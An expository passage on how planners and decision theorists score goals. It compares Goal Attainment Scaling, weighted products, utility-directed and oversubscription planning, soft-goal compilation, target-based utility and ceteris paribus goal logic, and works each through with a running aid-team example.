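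*Goal Attainment Scaling in rehabilitation* (Krasny-Pacini, Hiebel and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a child with a brain injury who wants to eat without help. The table shows Kiresuk and Sherman's levels next to the child's scale for eating a bowl of mashed potatoes.

| Score | Level | The child's result |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | Worst outcome thought likely | Starts the bowl but cannot finish it |
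| −1 | Less than expected | Finishes in more than 15 minutes |
| 0 | Expected | Finishes in 11 to 15 minutes |
| +1 | More than expected | Finishes in 7 to 11 minutes |
| +2 | Best outcome anticipated | Eats at nearly normal speed |

A single figure, the T-score, combines the goals. If xᵢ is the score on goal i and wᵢ is its weight,

T = 50 + 10·Σwᵢxᵢ / √[(1 − ρ)·Σwᵢ² + ρ·(Σwᵢ)²].

Here ρ is the average correlation between a patient's scores on different goals, which Kiresuk and Sherman suggest setting at 0.3. They assume each score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The square root is then the standard deviation of the weighted sum, and dividing by it gives T-scores a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

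Walking downstairs had a weight of 4 and a score of 0. The child's two other goals were eating, with a weight of 2 and a score of −1, and packing a school bag, with a weight of 1 and a score of +1. The weighted sum is 0 − 2 + 1 = −1. The squared weights add up to 21, and the square of the summed weights is 49, so the square root is √(0.7 × 21 + 0.3 × 49) = √29.4 = 5.42. The T-score is 50 − 10/5.42, or 48.2. With equal weights, the scores would cancel out and the T-score would be 50.

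Recoding the levels can change which patient scores higher, even when the levels stay in the same order. Suppose two patients each have two equally weighted goals. One scores 0 on both, and the other scores −1 and +1, so both have a T-score of 50. The second patient's T-score would be 53.1 if the level above the expected one counted as 1.5, and 46.9 if it counted as 0.5.

### Are the levels evenly spaced?

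Krasny-Pacini and colleagues argue that the levels are only ordinal. They ask whether a child walking downstairs finds it as hard to let go of the carer's hand as to let go of the handrail. They also report a simulation by Tennant, who compared the ordinary T-scores of 300 imaginary patients with T-scores based on levels adjusted using the Rasch model, a statistical method for estimating the distances between levels. The two T-scores differed by more than ten points, which Krasny-Pacini and colleagues consider clinically significant, for 14.7 per cent of the patients. The exact percentage depends on how Tennant simulated the patients.

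Users of the method try to keep the steps equally difficult. The checklist for clinicians in *Goal Attainment Scaling in Rehabilitation* (Bard-Pondarré, Villepinte and colleagues, 2023) calls for levels "as equidistant as possible", but includes the caveat that nobody can achieve true equidistance or test for it.

The main defence is that uneven steps matter little when researchers compare groups. Kiresuk and Sherman designed the T-score for trials that randomly assign patients to treatments. They argued that badly set scales would not affect such comparisons, though they advised caution in comparing T-scores over time or between programmes. In *The Goal Attainment Scaling Method Is Robust to Violations of Normality* (2021), Dunn, Stanley and colleagues simulated trials with 40 to 80 patients, using two ways of spacing the levels. The spacing usually changed a trial's chance of detecting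 a treatment's effect by less than one percentage point, but it did change the T-scores themselves and slightly altered the estimated size of large effects.

Krasny-Pacini and colleagues discuss another defence, by Malec, who found that T-scores correlated similarly with other rehabilitation measures whether he used the numbers or only their ranks. They reply that this doesn't make the T-score a valid measure. Two sets of scores can agree closely across a whole group and still disagree about particular patients. Choosing between two plans is like comparing two patients, so these defences don't help much. The spacing between scores could matter even in a trial, if one treatment gave everyone a middling result and another gave some patients very good results and others very bad ones.

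Krasny-Pacini and colleagues recommend replacing the T-score with medians and rank-based statistical tests. The child's scores are −1, 0 and +1, so the median is 0, the expected level. It would still be the expected level if other numbers, in the same order, stood for the levels. But a median ignores much of the information in the scores. Scores of −2, 0 and 0 on three goals have the same median as scores of 0, 0 and +2, although the second set is better on two goals and equal on the third.

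The median also requires the levels to be comparable between goals. *Statistical analysis of Goal Attainment Scaling endpoints in randomised trials* (Urach, Gaasterland and colleagues, 2018) describes the levels as an ordinal scale common to all goals. But the levels compare results with expectations, which can differ from how much people value the results. Suppose the aid team expects to vaccinate 600 people and repair four pumps. If each level represents 100 people or one pump, equal weights make 100 vaccinations worth one repaired pump. If vaccine deliveries then become less predictable and the team widens the steps to 200 people, a repaired pump becomes worth 200 vaccinations, even though nobody on the team values vaccinations less than before.

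The T-score also depends on the number of goals. A patient at −2 on a single goal has a T-score of 30, while one at −2 on three equally weighted goals has a T-score of 23. The score is lower because being two steps below expectations on three goals at once is more unusual. That makes less sense if the score is meant to measure how well the patient is doing, since splitting the first patient's goal into three similar ones would lower their score.

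### Multiplying instead of adding

If each quantity has a ratio scale, ranking plans by the product of the quantities doesn't depend on the units. Suppose the team scores plans C and E by multiplying hours by dollars, where a lower score is better. C scores 9 × 450 = 4,050, and E scores 5 × 5,000 = 25,000. In minutes and cents, both scores are 6,000 times as large, so C still ranks first. If the team added hours to dollars instead, a change of units could reverse the ranking.

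In general, a weighted product raises each quantity to a power before multiplying. For quantities x and y with exponents a and b, the score is xᵃ·yᵇ. If new units multiply x by k and y by m, the score becomes

(kx)ᵃ·(my)ᵇ = kᵃmᵇ·xᵃyᵇ.

The factor kᵃmᵇ is the same for every plan, so the ranking doesn't change. The argument would fail for temperatures in Celsius, because switching to Fahrenheit also adds a constant.

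The team still has to choose the exponents, because nothing about hours or dollars determines whether an exponent should be 1 or 5. The exponents set a rate of exchange in percentage terms. For small changes, the percentage change in the score is about a times the percentage change in x plus b times the percentage change in y. If hours and dollars both have an exponent of 1, a plan that takes 1 per cent less time can cost about 1 per cent more and still get the same score. If the exponent on hours is 3 instead, the plan can cost about 3 per cent more. Plans C and E tie when the exponent on hours is about 4.1, and with any higher exponent the team takes the helicopter.

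The percentages also imply a dollar price for an hour, which varies from plan to plan. With both exponents at 1, the team would pay about $50 to save an hour from Plan C, which costs $450 and takes nine hours. Starting from Plan E, it would pay about $1,000, because an hour is a fifth of the time and $1,000 is a fifth of the cost. So the more the team is already spending, the more it will pay for an hour, which is odd for a team short of money. The logarithm of a weighted product is a weighted sum of logarithms, so anyone using this method is in effect using a utility function of a particular shape.

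Zeros also cause trouble, because a plan that vaccinates 200 people and supplies nobody with water scores 200 × 0 = 0, the same as doing nothing. If the team scores its three yes-or-no goals as 1 or 0 and multiplies them, plans A to D all score 0 and E scores 1, so the product is now a goal test.

### How far is a cathedral from the ideal?

In *On Goal-Models*, a February 2026 post, Richard Ngo proposes understanding goals as models of how an agent wants the world to be, instead of as utility functions. He says the idea is not yet fully formed. It appeals to him partly because it lets us talk about the "distance" between an agent's beliefs and its goal, and about moving towards the goal.

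Ngo gives the example of an architect with an ideal cathedral in mind. He thinks it might be very hard to meaningfully score how far an actual cathedral is from the ideal, or to say whether the architect would prefer a given chance of one cathedral to a different chance of another. He suspects these are the wrong questions. The architect keeps moving in whatever direction seems to lead toward the ideal, as a rocket fixed on a target keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss.

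An ordinal scale is enough for this kind of steering, because the architect only needs to know whether a change would bring the design closer to the ideal. "Halfway there" would need a ratio scale, and a zero at the ideal isn't enough to make the scale one. Distances of 0, 1 and 2 put three designs in the same order as distances of 0, 1 and 10, with the same zero, but the second design is halfway between the others only in the first set.

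Even an ordinal scale can be hard to get if the architect has to build it from separate features. Suppose one design misses the ideal by 1 in its tower and 3 in its nave, and another misses by 2 in each. Adding the misses gives a tie. Straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squares, puts the second design closer, at 2.83 against 3.16. If the nave's unit were twice as large, the misses would be (1, 1.5) and (2, 1), and the first design would be closer. Ngo can avoid the problem by saying that the architect orders the designs by judging each cathedral as a whole, including how its parts fit together, rather than by using a formula.

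A distance could also come from probabilities. Ngo takes inspiration from predictive processing, a theory in which beliefs and goals both generate predictions. If a goal-model gave each outcome a probability, an outcome's distance could be how surprising it would be under the model. An outcome with probability 1/2 would be one bit away, and one with probability 1/4 would be two bits away. But an agent that minimised this distance on average would be maximising expected utility, with the logarithm of the probability as its utility function. The post doesn't define distance this way, and Ngo is dissatisfied with treating such models only as predictors of observations.

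The replies to *On Goal-Models* also don't settle which scale a goal-model uses. One commenter writes that a goal-model can sometimes yield a ranking of outcomes or a set of equivalent utility functions, but perhaps only approximately or within a limited domain. Another describes decision transformers, programs that predict which actions an agent would take given that it succeeds, and then take those actions. They have no utility function, and a user can't necessarily get a probability of success from them. They often perform decently, but don't reliably choose the action most likely to succeed.

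Ngo accepts that steering works best close to the goal. A high school student who wants to run a major company can't simply keep adjusting her course, and has to select a plan by how likely it is to succeed. Probabilities are enough if only success counts. But suppose one plan gives her a 0.5 chance of becoming chief executive and otherwise leads nowhere, while another gives her a 0.4 chance and otherwise makes her finance director. If leading nowhere has a utility of 0, becoming chief executive 1, and becoming finance director d, the second plan has the higher expected utility when 0.4 + 0.6·d is more than 0.5, so d must be more than a sixth. To choose by expected utility, she has to judge whether becoming finance director would be more than a sixth as large an improvement on getting nowhere as becoming chief executive, and she can't work that out from a ranking of the three outcomes.

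## Models that put prices on goals and actions

The student choosing between two careers needs a number for how much she values each outcome, which her ranking does not give. In the 1990s, some planning researchers began to ask users for such numbers. They kept the goals of classical planning because a program needs something to work backwards from. But they gave each goal a value and lowered each plan's score according to the resources it used.

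### Value, lateness and fuel

*Utility-Directed Planning* (Williamson and Hanks, 1994) presents a planner called PYRRHUS, whose user describes each goal in three parts. A formula states the condition to achieve, as in STRIPS. A coefficient gives the goal's value relative to the other goals. A decay function gives the share of that value that a plan earns by achieving the goal at a given time. This share is 1 until the deadline and can only fall afterwards. The user also supplies a "residual utility" function for resources, which falls as the plan uses more of them.

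The decay function can change which plan is best. At the dollar prices used earlier, Plan A scored $2,250 and Plan C $2,100. If the credit for the promise falls steadily from $500 at 18:00 to nothing at midnight, Plan C, which gets home at 21:00, earns half the credit and overtakes A with $2,350. If the credit ran out at 22:00 instead, C would earn only $125 and A would stay ahead.

Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, work out the theory behind this kind of model. Of 67 papers on planning algorithms that they found in the proceedings of three conferences, 55 still judged a plan only by whether it achieved its goal. In the simplest form of their model, the utility of an outcome is

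U = k₁·U₁ + k₂·U₂ + … + kₙ·Uₙ + kᵣ·Uᵣ.

Each of U₁ to Uₙ measures how fully the outcome satisfies one goal, and Uᵣ measures how good its use of resources is. The k's are weights, and the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between two goals, or between a goal and resources.

The user also decides how much credit a partly satisfied goal gets. If the goal is to have a block on top of a red block, the user might give 0.7 for putting it on a block of another colour and nothing for leaving it on the table. The user can give no credit for Blythe's box of broken china. Haddawy and Hanks give no partial credit for "the truck is loaded and fuelled", because a loaded truck with no fuel is useless.

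Adding up the values of separate goals gives the wrong total when the goals interact, as the vaccines and the pump do if the clinic can't vaccinate anyone without clean water. Haddawy and Hanks suggest merging such goals into one. The user must then assign a value to each combination of the merged parts, which means eight values for three yes-or-no parts.

### Two deliveries of tomatoes

Their worked example is a delivery of four tons of tomatoes to a warehouse, with a deadline 240 minutes away. Tomatoes that arrive more than 40 minutes late are worthless. With the weights they choose, a ton that arrives in minute i, counting the deadline as minute 1, adds (41 − i)/82 to the utility. Deliveries before the deadline count as arriving at the deadline.

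They compare two plans, both of which deliver only two tons. The first has an even chance of delivering both tons in minute 1 or one ton in each of the first two minutes. Its expected utility is

0.5 × 80/82 + 0.5 × 79/82 = 0.970.

The second has a 0.4 chance of delivering both tons in minute 1 and a 0.6 chance of delivering both in minute 2. It scores

0.4 × 80/82 + 0.6 × 78/82 = 0.961.

The first plan wins because its tomatoes arrive earlier on average. A goal test that required four tons by the deadline would fail both.

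The weights come from questions about gambles. For example, the user has to say what chance of a perfectly steady delivery, with no delivery otherwise, would be as good as receiving a tenth of a ton in the first minute and nothing afterwards. The paper's imaginary user answers 2/41, but a real user is unlikely to give such an exact answer.

Numbers obtained this way can have consequences the user did not intend. When Haddawy and Hanks add fuel to the example, they give it a weight of 0.02, with Uᵣ running from 0 to 1 over ten gallons. Using all ten gallons therefore lowers utility by 0.02, while delivering two tons one minute late lowers it by 2/82, or 0.024. The planner would burn all ten gallons to deliver two tons one minute sooner. A user who finds this absurd has to change the weight.

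### Searching for the best plan

Once goals and resources have values, a planner can no longer stop at the first plan that achieves the goal. PYRRHUS calculates the highest and lowest values that an unfinished plan could end up with. If the highest is below another plan's lowest, PYRRHUS drops the unfinished plan. The explicit goals still help it choose which actions to add.

Williamson and Hanks tested PYRRHUS on versions of 13 cargo-delivery problems. Rules of thumb that had sped up ordinary planning generally sped up the search for the best plan even more, because they quickly led to a good plan that the program could compare the others against. When the deadline was so early that every plan missed it, finding the best plan was easier than finding any plan that achieved the goal. It was harder when the deadline was late, presumably because many plans then had nearly the same value, so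 PYRRHUS could drop fewer of them early.

A planner can rule out many plans without using prices. Haddawy and Hanks describe a fuller version of the tomato problem with 41 possible plans, which differ in the truck, the roads and the number of trips. A closed truck takes longer and burns more fuel on the valley road than on the mountain road, and delivers the same tomatoes either way. Anyone who prefers early deliveries and lower fuel use can therefore rule out the valley road for that truck. Such comparisons reduce the 41 plans to 13, and the planner needs the weights only to choose among those.

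### More goals than the budget allows

NASA's planning problems often include more goals than any plan can achieve. Astronomers ask for more observations than a space telescope can make, and geologists want a Mars rover to visit more rocks than its battery allows. Smith (2004), in *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning*, points out that most planners would report failure in such cases, because they only accept plans that achieve every goal.

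In his example, a rover at one rock has four units of energy. Taking a sample there uses three units, photographing the rock uses one, and driving to a second rock and photographing it uses three. The rover has enough energy for either the sample and the first photograph or both photographs. The choice depends only on whether a sample is worth more than a photograph.

The costs are harder to handle than the values because achieving one goal can change the cost of another. Suppose the rover has eight units of energy and starts four units away from each rock, and the rocks are two units apart. On its own, the sample takes seven units and each photograph takes five. The rover can still take both photographs, because driving to the first rock, photographing it, driving to the second and photographing that takes 4 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 8 units. The second photograph adds three units instead of five, so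 adding the separate costs would wrongly rule out this plan. Smith's method first solves a simplified routing problem, like that of a salesman who collects prizes in different cities on a fixed amount of petrol, and uses the answer to suggest goals to the planner.

Researchers now distinguish two versions of the problem. According to *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (Speck, 2022), net-benefit planning treats the values of goals and the costs of actions as comparable and subtracts the costs from the values. Oversubscription planning, which does not treat them as comparable, sets a limit on cost and looks for the most valuable set of goals that can be achieved within it.

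Speck gives the example of a rover with a drone whose battery holds 20 units. One picture is worth 10 and another is worth 15. Taking both would use 24 units, so the best plan is to take only the second, which uses 18. Choosing this plan requires valuing the pictures on a common scale, but battery power doesn't have to be valued on that scale.

The two versions can disagree even if the battery is large enough for both pictures. Suppose each unit of power has a fixed price. If the price is below 25/24 (about 1.04), taking both pictures has a positive net benefit and beats taking only the second. At any higher price, taking only the second picture has a negative net benefit, so the drone should stay where it is or take only the cheaper one. No fixed price makes the 18-unit flight the best choice, though it is the best choice under the limit.

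### Turning soft goals into required ones

A soft goal is one that a plan may leave unmet, losing a stated value. A net-benefit planner has to decide which soft goals to pursue as well as how to achieve them. In *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, Emil Keyder and Hector Geffner prove that this doesn't require special programs. They show how to rewrite any such problem as an ordinary one, in which every goal is required and the best plan is the one with the lowest total action cost.

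For each soft goal, the rewritten problem adds a requirement that the goal be settled. If the plan has achieved the soft goal, the planner can settle it with an action called "collect", which has no cost. If not, it must use "forgo", which costs as much as the goal is worth. Both must come after another action, "end", and only they can follow it. Without "end", the planner could collect for the aid team's promise while the team is at home at noon, and then have it drive away for the night.

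Let c be what the plan's own actions cost. The total cost of the rewritten plan is then

c + (value of the goals it misses)
= c + (value of all goals) − (value of the goals it achieves)
= (value of all goals) − (net benefit).

The combined value of all the goals is the same for every plan, so ranking plans from lowest to highest total cost gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest net benefit. The table shows this for the aid team at the earlier prices, with hours included in the cost of acting.

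| Plan | Cost of acting | Cost of forgoing | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $250 | $1,000 (pump) | $1,250 | $2,250 |
| C | $900 | $500 (promise) | $1,400 | $2,100 |
| D | $1,100 | $500 (promise) | $1,600 | $1,900 |
| B | $500 | $2,000 (vaccines) | $2,500 | $1,000 |
| E | $5,250 | none | $5,250 | −$1,750 |

The last two columns add up to $3,500 in every row. The new problem requires all the goals, but it still uses the prices as the costs of forgoing them, so it doesn't help a team that cannot say what its promise is worth.

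Keyder and Geffner then compared planners on problems from a 2008 international competition. Among planners that guarantee the best plan, the most successful specialist planner solved 71 of 180 problems in their original form, while an ordinary planner called HSP*₀ solved 78 of the rewritten ones. Among faster planners without that guarantee, an ordinary planner called LAMA found the best plan, or tied for it, on 97 of 110 rewritten problems, while the best specialist planner did so on 34.

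The comparison shows that ordinary planners can handle rewritten problems well, but it doesn't show that rewriting always helps. One planner, Mips-XXL, solved 55 problems in their original form and 50 after rewriting. The specialist version of HSP* solved only 49, partly because it worked through roughly every possible subset of the soft goals. The ordinary versions also used a different search method. An earlier study had found that rewriting made results worse. Keyder and Geffner attribute this to a planner whose cost estimates led it to forgo every goal, and to the many equivalent orders in which it could collect and forgo goals, a problem they avoid by fixing the order.

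### The aid team at different prices

Net benefit can also show how a choice depends on an uncertain price. Suppose the team is willing to say only how its goals compare, with the vaccines worth 5 units, the pump 4 and the promise 3. Let r be the number of dollars the team would pay for one unit. If we leave hours unpriced, the plans score as follows.

| Plan | Units achieved | Net benefit | r = $100 | r = $1,000 | r = $2,000 |
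|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 + 3 = 8 | 8r − 100 | $700 | $7,900 | $15,900 |
| B | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7r − 300 | $400 | $6,700 | $13,700 |
| C | 5 + 4 = 9 | 9r − 450 | $450 | $8,550 | $17,550 |
| D | 5 + 4 = 9 | 9r − 600 | $300 | $8,400 | $17,400 |
| E | 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 | 12r − 5,000 | −$3,800 | $7,000 | $19,000 |

Plan C beats A when 9r − 450 is more than 8r − 100, which means that r is above $350. Plan E beats C when 12r − 5,000 is more than 9r − 450. This requires 3r to exceed 4,550, so r must be above about $1,517. Of the five plans, A is therefore best below $350, C between $350 and $1,517, and E above that. B is never best, because A achieves more units for less money, and D always scores $150 less than C. (Staying at base costs nothing and keeps the promise, for a score of 3r. It beats even A if r is below $20.)

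So the team doesn't need an exact price. If it is confident that a unit is worth between $500 and $1,000, it should choose C.

The team does need to be careful about the units. Moving from A to C gives up the promise for the pump and gains only one unit, so a small change in either value has a large effect. If the promise were worth 3.8 units instead of 3, the gain would be only 0.2 units, and C would not overtake A until r reached $1,750. But E, which adds the pump to what A achieves, overtakes A when 4r exceeds $4,900, which happens once r passes $1,225. The team would then switch directly from A, the cheapest plan, to E, the helicopter plan, and C would never be best.

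Net benefit also scores each plan on its own, so Pollock's objection applies to it. Adding an unrelated errand to one plan could change how the plans rank.

### A bonus for success

When plans may fail, an agent that gives strict priority to reaching the goal would spend $9,990 to raise the chance of a delivery from 0.98 to 0.99. Putting a price on success avoids this. In *GUBS* ("Goals with Utility-Based Semantics"), Freire and Delgado (2017) propose a criterion that lets the agent trade the chance of success against cost but still favours reaching the goal. An outcome with total cost c has a utility of u(c) if the agent misses the goal and u(c) + K if it reaches it. The function u falls as cost rises but stays within fixed limits, and the bonus K is at least as large as the distance between them, so any outcome that reaches the goal is better than any that does not.

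Take u(c) = e^(−c/10,000), which falls from 1 towards 0. It is 0.999 for the $10 plan and 0.368 for the $10,000 plan.

| Bonus K | $10 plan, 0.98 chance | $10,000 plan, 0.99 chance | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 + 0.98 = 1.979 | 0.368 + 0.99 = 1.358 | $10 plan |
| 100 | 0.999 + 98 = 98.999 | 0.368 + 99 = 99.368 | $10,000 plan |

The choice changes when K is about 63. Crispino, Freire and Delgado describe the criterion as a combination of goal prioritisation and expected utility theory, and it keeps some of the extremity of strict priority. Even when K is only 1, a certain success that costs a million dollars beats a certain failure that costs nothing. The agent weighs cost against success only when the difference in probability is small enough.

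Oddly, the shape of u also makes the agent behave like someone who commits the sunk-cost error, although it is maximising expected utility. The first $10,000 that the agent spends lowers u by 0.632, but the third lowers it by only 0.086. An agent that has already spent $20,000 will therefore spend another $10,000 for a much smaller improvement in its chances than it would have accepted at the start.

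Choosing K is still difficult because few people know what success is worth on such a scale. *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Chanel and Watanabe, 2026) lets the user set a minimum probability of success instead. The aim is to minimise cost over successful attempts only, subject to that minimum, but this is hard to do directly. The paper's approximation still uses a utility function with a reward for reaching the goal, and a formula gives a reward large enough that the best policy meets the minimum.

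A simple argument shows why such a reward exists. Suppose u lies between 0 and 1, the highest attainable probability of success is 0.99, and the user requires 0.95. With a reward of K, the policy with the highest probability scores at least 0.99·K, while any policy that falls short of 0.95 scores less than 0.95·K + 1. The first score must be higher if 0.04·K is at least 1, so a reward of 25 is enough. If the user required 0.98, the argument would need a reward of 100, and this figure grows without limit as the requirement approaches 0.99. The user no longer has to supply a price, but the formula's price reflects the required probability, not how much anyone wants the goal.

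### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

Prices can disappear from the description altogether. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, start with an agent who wants to meet a target but is not sure what the target is. A company may not know exactly what its customers will require, and a person who wants to "be successful" seldom knows how much money or leisure that takes. If T is the uncertain target, the utility of a result x is the probability that x is good enough:

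U(x) = P(T ≤ x).

Suppose the aid team doesn't know how many doses a clinic needs. The need is 100 doses with probability 0.4, 200 with probability 0.3, 300 with probability 0.2 and 400 with probability 0.1. Delivering 100 doses then meets the need with probability 0.4, 200 with probability 0.7, and 300 with probability 0.9. A plan that is sure to deliver 200 doses has a 0.7 chance of meeting the target. One that delivers 100 or 300 with equal probability has a chance of

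0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65.

The plans deliver the same amount on average, but the team should prefer the sure one. A utility theorist would call the team risk-averse, give the three amounts utilities of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and do the same calculation. When plans are scored by the goals they achieve, the team is cautious because low targets are more likely than high ones.

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility from a set of axioms about preference. Bordley and LiCalzi prove that an agent who maximises the probability of meeting an uncertain target satisfies the same axioms, provided that the target is independent of the plan's result. An observer therefore can't tell from the agent's choices whether it is maximising that probability or expected utility.

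The independence condition matters. Suppose a flood occurs half the time. In a flood the clinic needs 300 doses but only 100 get through, and otherwise it needs 100 and 300 get through. The plan therefore meets the need half the time. Treating need and delivery as independent would give a chance of 0.75, because 300 doses are always enough and 100 are enough half the time. In such cases, Bordley and LiCalzi recommend setting a separate target for each state of the world, which they think people find easier than comparing utilities across states.

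*Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* compares some cases with several goals to the reliability of machines, where a system may need all its parts to work or only one of them. But *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that some utility functions over several attributes cannot be translated into targets. The aid team's values can be translated by dividing 5, 4 and 3 by their total, which gives 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12. These could be the probabilities that the vaccines, the pump or the promise will turn out to be the only goal that matters. Plan A's 8 units then become an 8/12 chance of achieving that goal. The team would find these probabilities no easier to supply than the values, since it already knows that it wants all three goals.

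### Was it utility maximisation all along?

Goal scoring is equivalent to utility maximisation for an agent that cares only about one goal. If success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, a plan's expected utility is its probability of success.

Haddawy and Hanks show that ranking plans by their probability of success agrees with expected utility for every pair of plans only if all successes are equally good and all failures are equally bad. Suppose an on-time success is worth 1, a late success 0.8 and a failure 0. A plan with a 0.9 chance of a late success is then more likely to succeed than a plan with a 0.8 chance of an on-time success, but its expected utility is lower (0.72 versus 0.8).

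Other ways of scoring by goals lead to different choices from utility maximisation. For example, a rule might pass any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. Under expected utility, raising the chance from 0.90 to 0.91 at the same cost is worth exactly as much as raising it from 0.945 to 0.955. Under this rule, the first change makes no difference, while the second turns a failing plan into a passing one. No assignment of utilities to success, failure and cost reproduces this. The majority rule for insurance plans differs even more, because it ranks plans in a cycle, which is impossible if each plan is scored with a single number.

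The theorist can still defend the claim by describing the outcomes in more detail. The insurance buyer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but "getting A when the alternative was B" and "getting A when the alternative was C" could count as different outcomes. That gives six outcomes instead of three, with no cycle among them.

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows that any agent can be described as maximising a utility function. The function gives an action a utility of 1 if the agent would take it after everything that has happened so far, and 0 otherwise. This description fits a robot that constantly twitches, and an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A". Shah was arguing that an AI system's intelligence alone does not prove that it has goals, and he calls the statement that it maximises expected utility "vacuous"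 if any behaviour would make it true.

Shah explains that his construction does not make von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem empty. The theorem tells an agent how to choose between gambles if it already has probabilities and a complete, consistent ranking of outcomes. It constrains behavior little when an outcome is an entire history of the universe, because an observer sees only one history and can always place it at the top of the ranking. It can constrain behavior more when outcomes are states of the world at a particular time, although Shah thinks utilities over such states leave out some of what people care about.

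The claim that goal scorers maximise utility is therefore worth disputing only when someone has specified in advance what counts as an outcome. Suppose the aid team's outcomes are the dollars it spends and the three goals, which are worth 5, 4 and 3 units. If the team chooses Plan C, r must be between $350 and $1,517, so keeping the promise is worth between $1,050 and $4,550. The team should then pay $1,000 for a boat that would get it home on time after both jobs. If it refuses, these values don't describe it. A utility function of Shah's kind would fit either choice, so the team could not have used it to decide.

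## Comparing plans that reach different goals at different costs

The offer of a boat is a test for a team that has valued its goals at 5, 4 and 3 units. A team without such numbers may know only that it wants the vaccines delivered, the pump repaired and the promise kept, and that it would rather spend fewer hours and dollars. From these preferences, the team can reject one of its five plans but can't rank the other four.

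### Wanting something, other things being equal

Wanting the pump repaired can't mean preferring every outcome with a working pump to every outcome without one, as *A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991) shows. On that reading, an outcome that achieves a goal is always at least as good as one that doesn't. Plan A keeps the promise and Plan C breaks it, so A is at least as good as C. But C repairs the pump and A doesn't, so C is at least as good as A, and the two are equally good. By the same reasoning, A and D are equally good. C and D are then equally good too, although D takes longer and costs more to do the same two jobs. With several independent goals, this reading implies that outcomes can differ in value only by whether they achieve all, some or none of the goals.

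Wellman and Doyle therefore compare only outcomes that are alike in every other respect. Let z stand for everything about an outcome except whether p holds. Then p is a goal if

(p, z) is at least as good as (not-p, z)

for every z that could occur both with p and without it. Circumstances can make a goal pointless, but they can't reverse the preference. Repairing the pump is a goal in this sense even if the village has no use for it in the rainy season. It would not be a goal if the well might be contaminated, because the team would then rather have the pump broken.

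Wellman and Doyle give the example of someone who prefers to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and not to wear one otherwise. Neither wearing the raincoat nor leaving it off is a goal. The person can form a goal by including the condition ("if I am out in the rain, I am wearing a raincoat") or by stating what the raincoat is for ("I am dry").

Whether something is a goal can also depend on how the person describes the outcomes. Suppose the description lists "out of the rain with a raincoat" and "out of the rain without one" as separate features. Taking the coat off indoors changes both, so other things are no longer equal and the comparison doesn't count. That leaves only comparisons between outcomes in the rain, so wearing a raincoat becomes a goal.

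The aid team's promise has a similar problem. The team leaves at noon, so the length of the trip determines whether it is home by 18:00. Two trips of the same length therefore can't differ in whether the team keeps its promise. The definition then has nothing to compare, so it counts both keeping the promise and breaking it as goals. To avoid this, the team has to consider other departure times. A nine-hour trip that started at 08:00 would keep the promise, and the team would prefer it to one that started at noon and ended at 21:00.

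### Splitting a goal into parts

Planners often combine goals or split them up, but the definition supports only some of these steps. If p is a goal and the planner holds q fixed as true, "p and q" is also a goal, because it is achieved exactly when p is. If q is held fixed as false, "p or q" is likewise achieved exactly when p is.

The reverse steps, which STRIPS and many later planners rely on, are not generally valid. Suppose a clinic can hold a vaccination session if the nurse is there and someone has taken the vaccines out of cold storage. Having both is best. Having neither is next best, because the nurse can work elsewhere and the vaccines stay fresh. If only the nurse is ready, she wastes a day, and if only the vaccines are ready, they spoil. Doyle and colleagues use an abstract case with this structure to show that "p and q" can be a goal when neither p nor q is. A planner that splits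 the goal in two and achieves only one half leaves the clinic worse off than if it had done nothing.

Alternatives can cause the same trouble. A team may want the pump repaired or the contaminated well sealed, but if it can repair the pump and clean the well, it would rather leave the well unsealed. Wellman and Doyle conclude that a planner's designers need further assumptions about preferences to justify splitting goals in this way.

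### Ranking the aid team's plans

Since the five plans differ in time and cost, none of them ranks above another under the strict definition. Wellman and Doyle suggest extending the idea to quantities such as cost, as long as the agent always prefers more of the quantity or always prefers less. The team can then rank one plan above another if it achieves every goal the other does, takes no longer, costs no more, and is better in at least one of these respects.

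This rule ranks only one of the ten pairs that the five plans form. C dominates D, but in every other pair, each plan is better than the other in some respect. The team can therefore reject D and list what it would gain and lose by choosing another plan instead of A.

| Instead of A | Gains | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| B | the pump | the vaccines, 1 hour and $200 |
| C | the pump | the promise, 6 hours and $350 |
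| E | the pump | 2 hours and $4,900 |

This shows that B, C and E are three ways of paying for the same pump, but not whether E is worth $4,900 more than A. The team could not reject E, however much it cost, because no other plan does both jobs and gets everyone home on time. It also could not reject staying at base, which keeps the promise and costs nothing.

More careful reasoning from the same goals would not fill these gaps. Doyle and colleagues prove that if a set of independent yes-or-no goals does not rank two outcomes, some preferences that fit all the goals favour the first outcome and others favour the second. The same is true here when hours and dollars also count. In the priced rankings, A came first at some prices and C or E at others, and all those prices fit with wanting each goal and wanting to spend less.

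Wellman and Doyle take this as proof that goals alone are an inadequate basis for rational action. They treat goals as an approximation to a complete ranking of outcomes, so on their view the team would have to look further into its preferences to find the rest of the ranking. But the ranking may have gaps even after the team has thought everything through, and the logic that Doyle and colleagues developed doesn't require it to be complete.

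### Unranked is different from equally good

Suppose the team has compared A and C carefully and doesn't find either at least as good as the other. Its preferences are then incomplete, which is different from finding the two plans equally good. If the team found them equally good, cutting the cost of A from $100 to $99 would make it prefer A to C. So if it still doesn't prefer A at $99, it didn't find the original plans equally good.

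The philosopher Elliott Thornley illustrates the test in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, even after a dollar is added to the egg.

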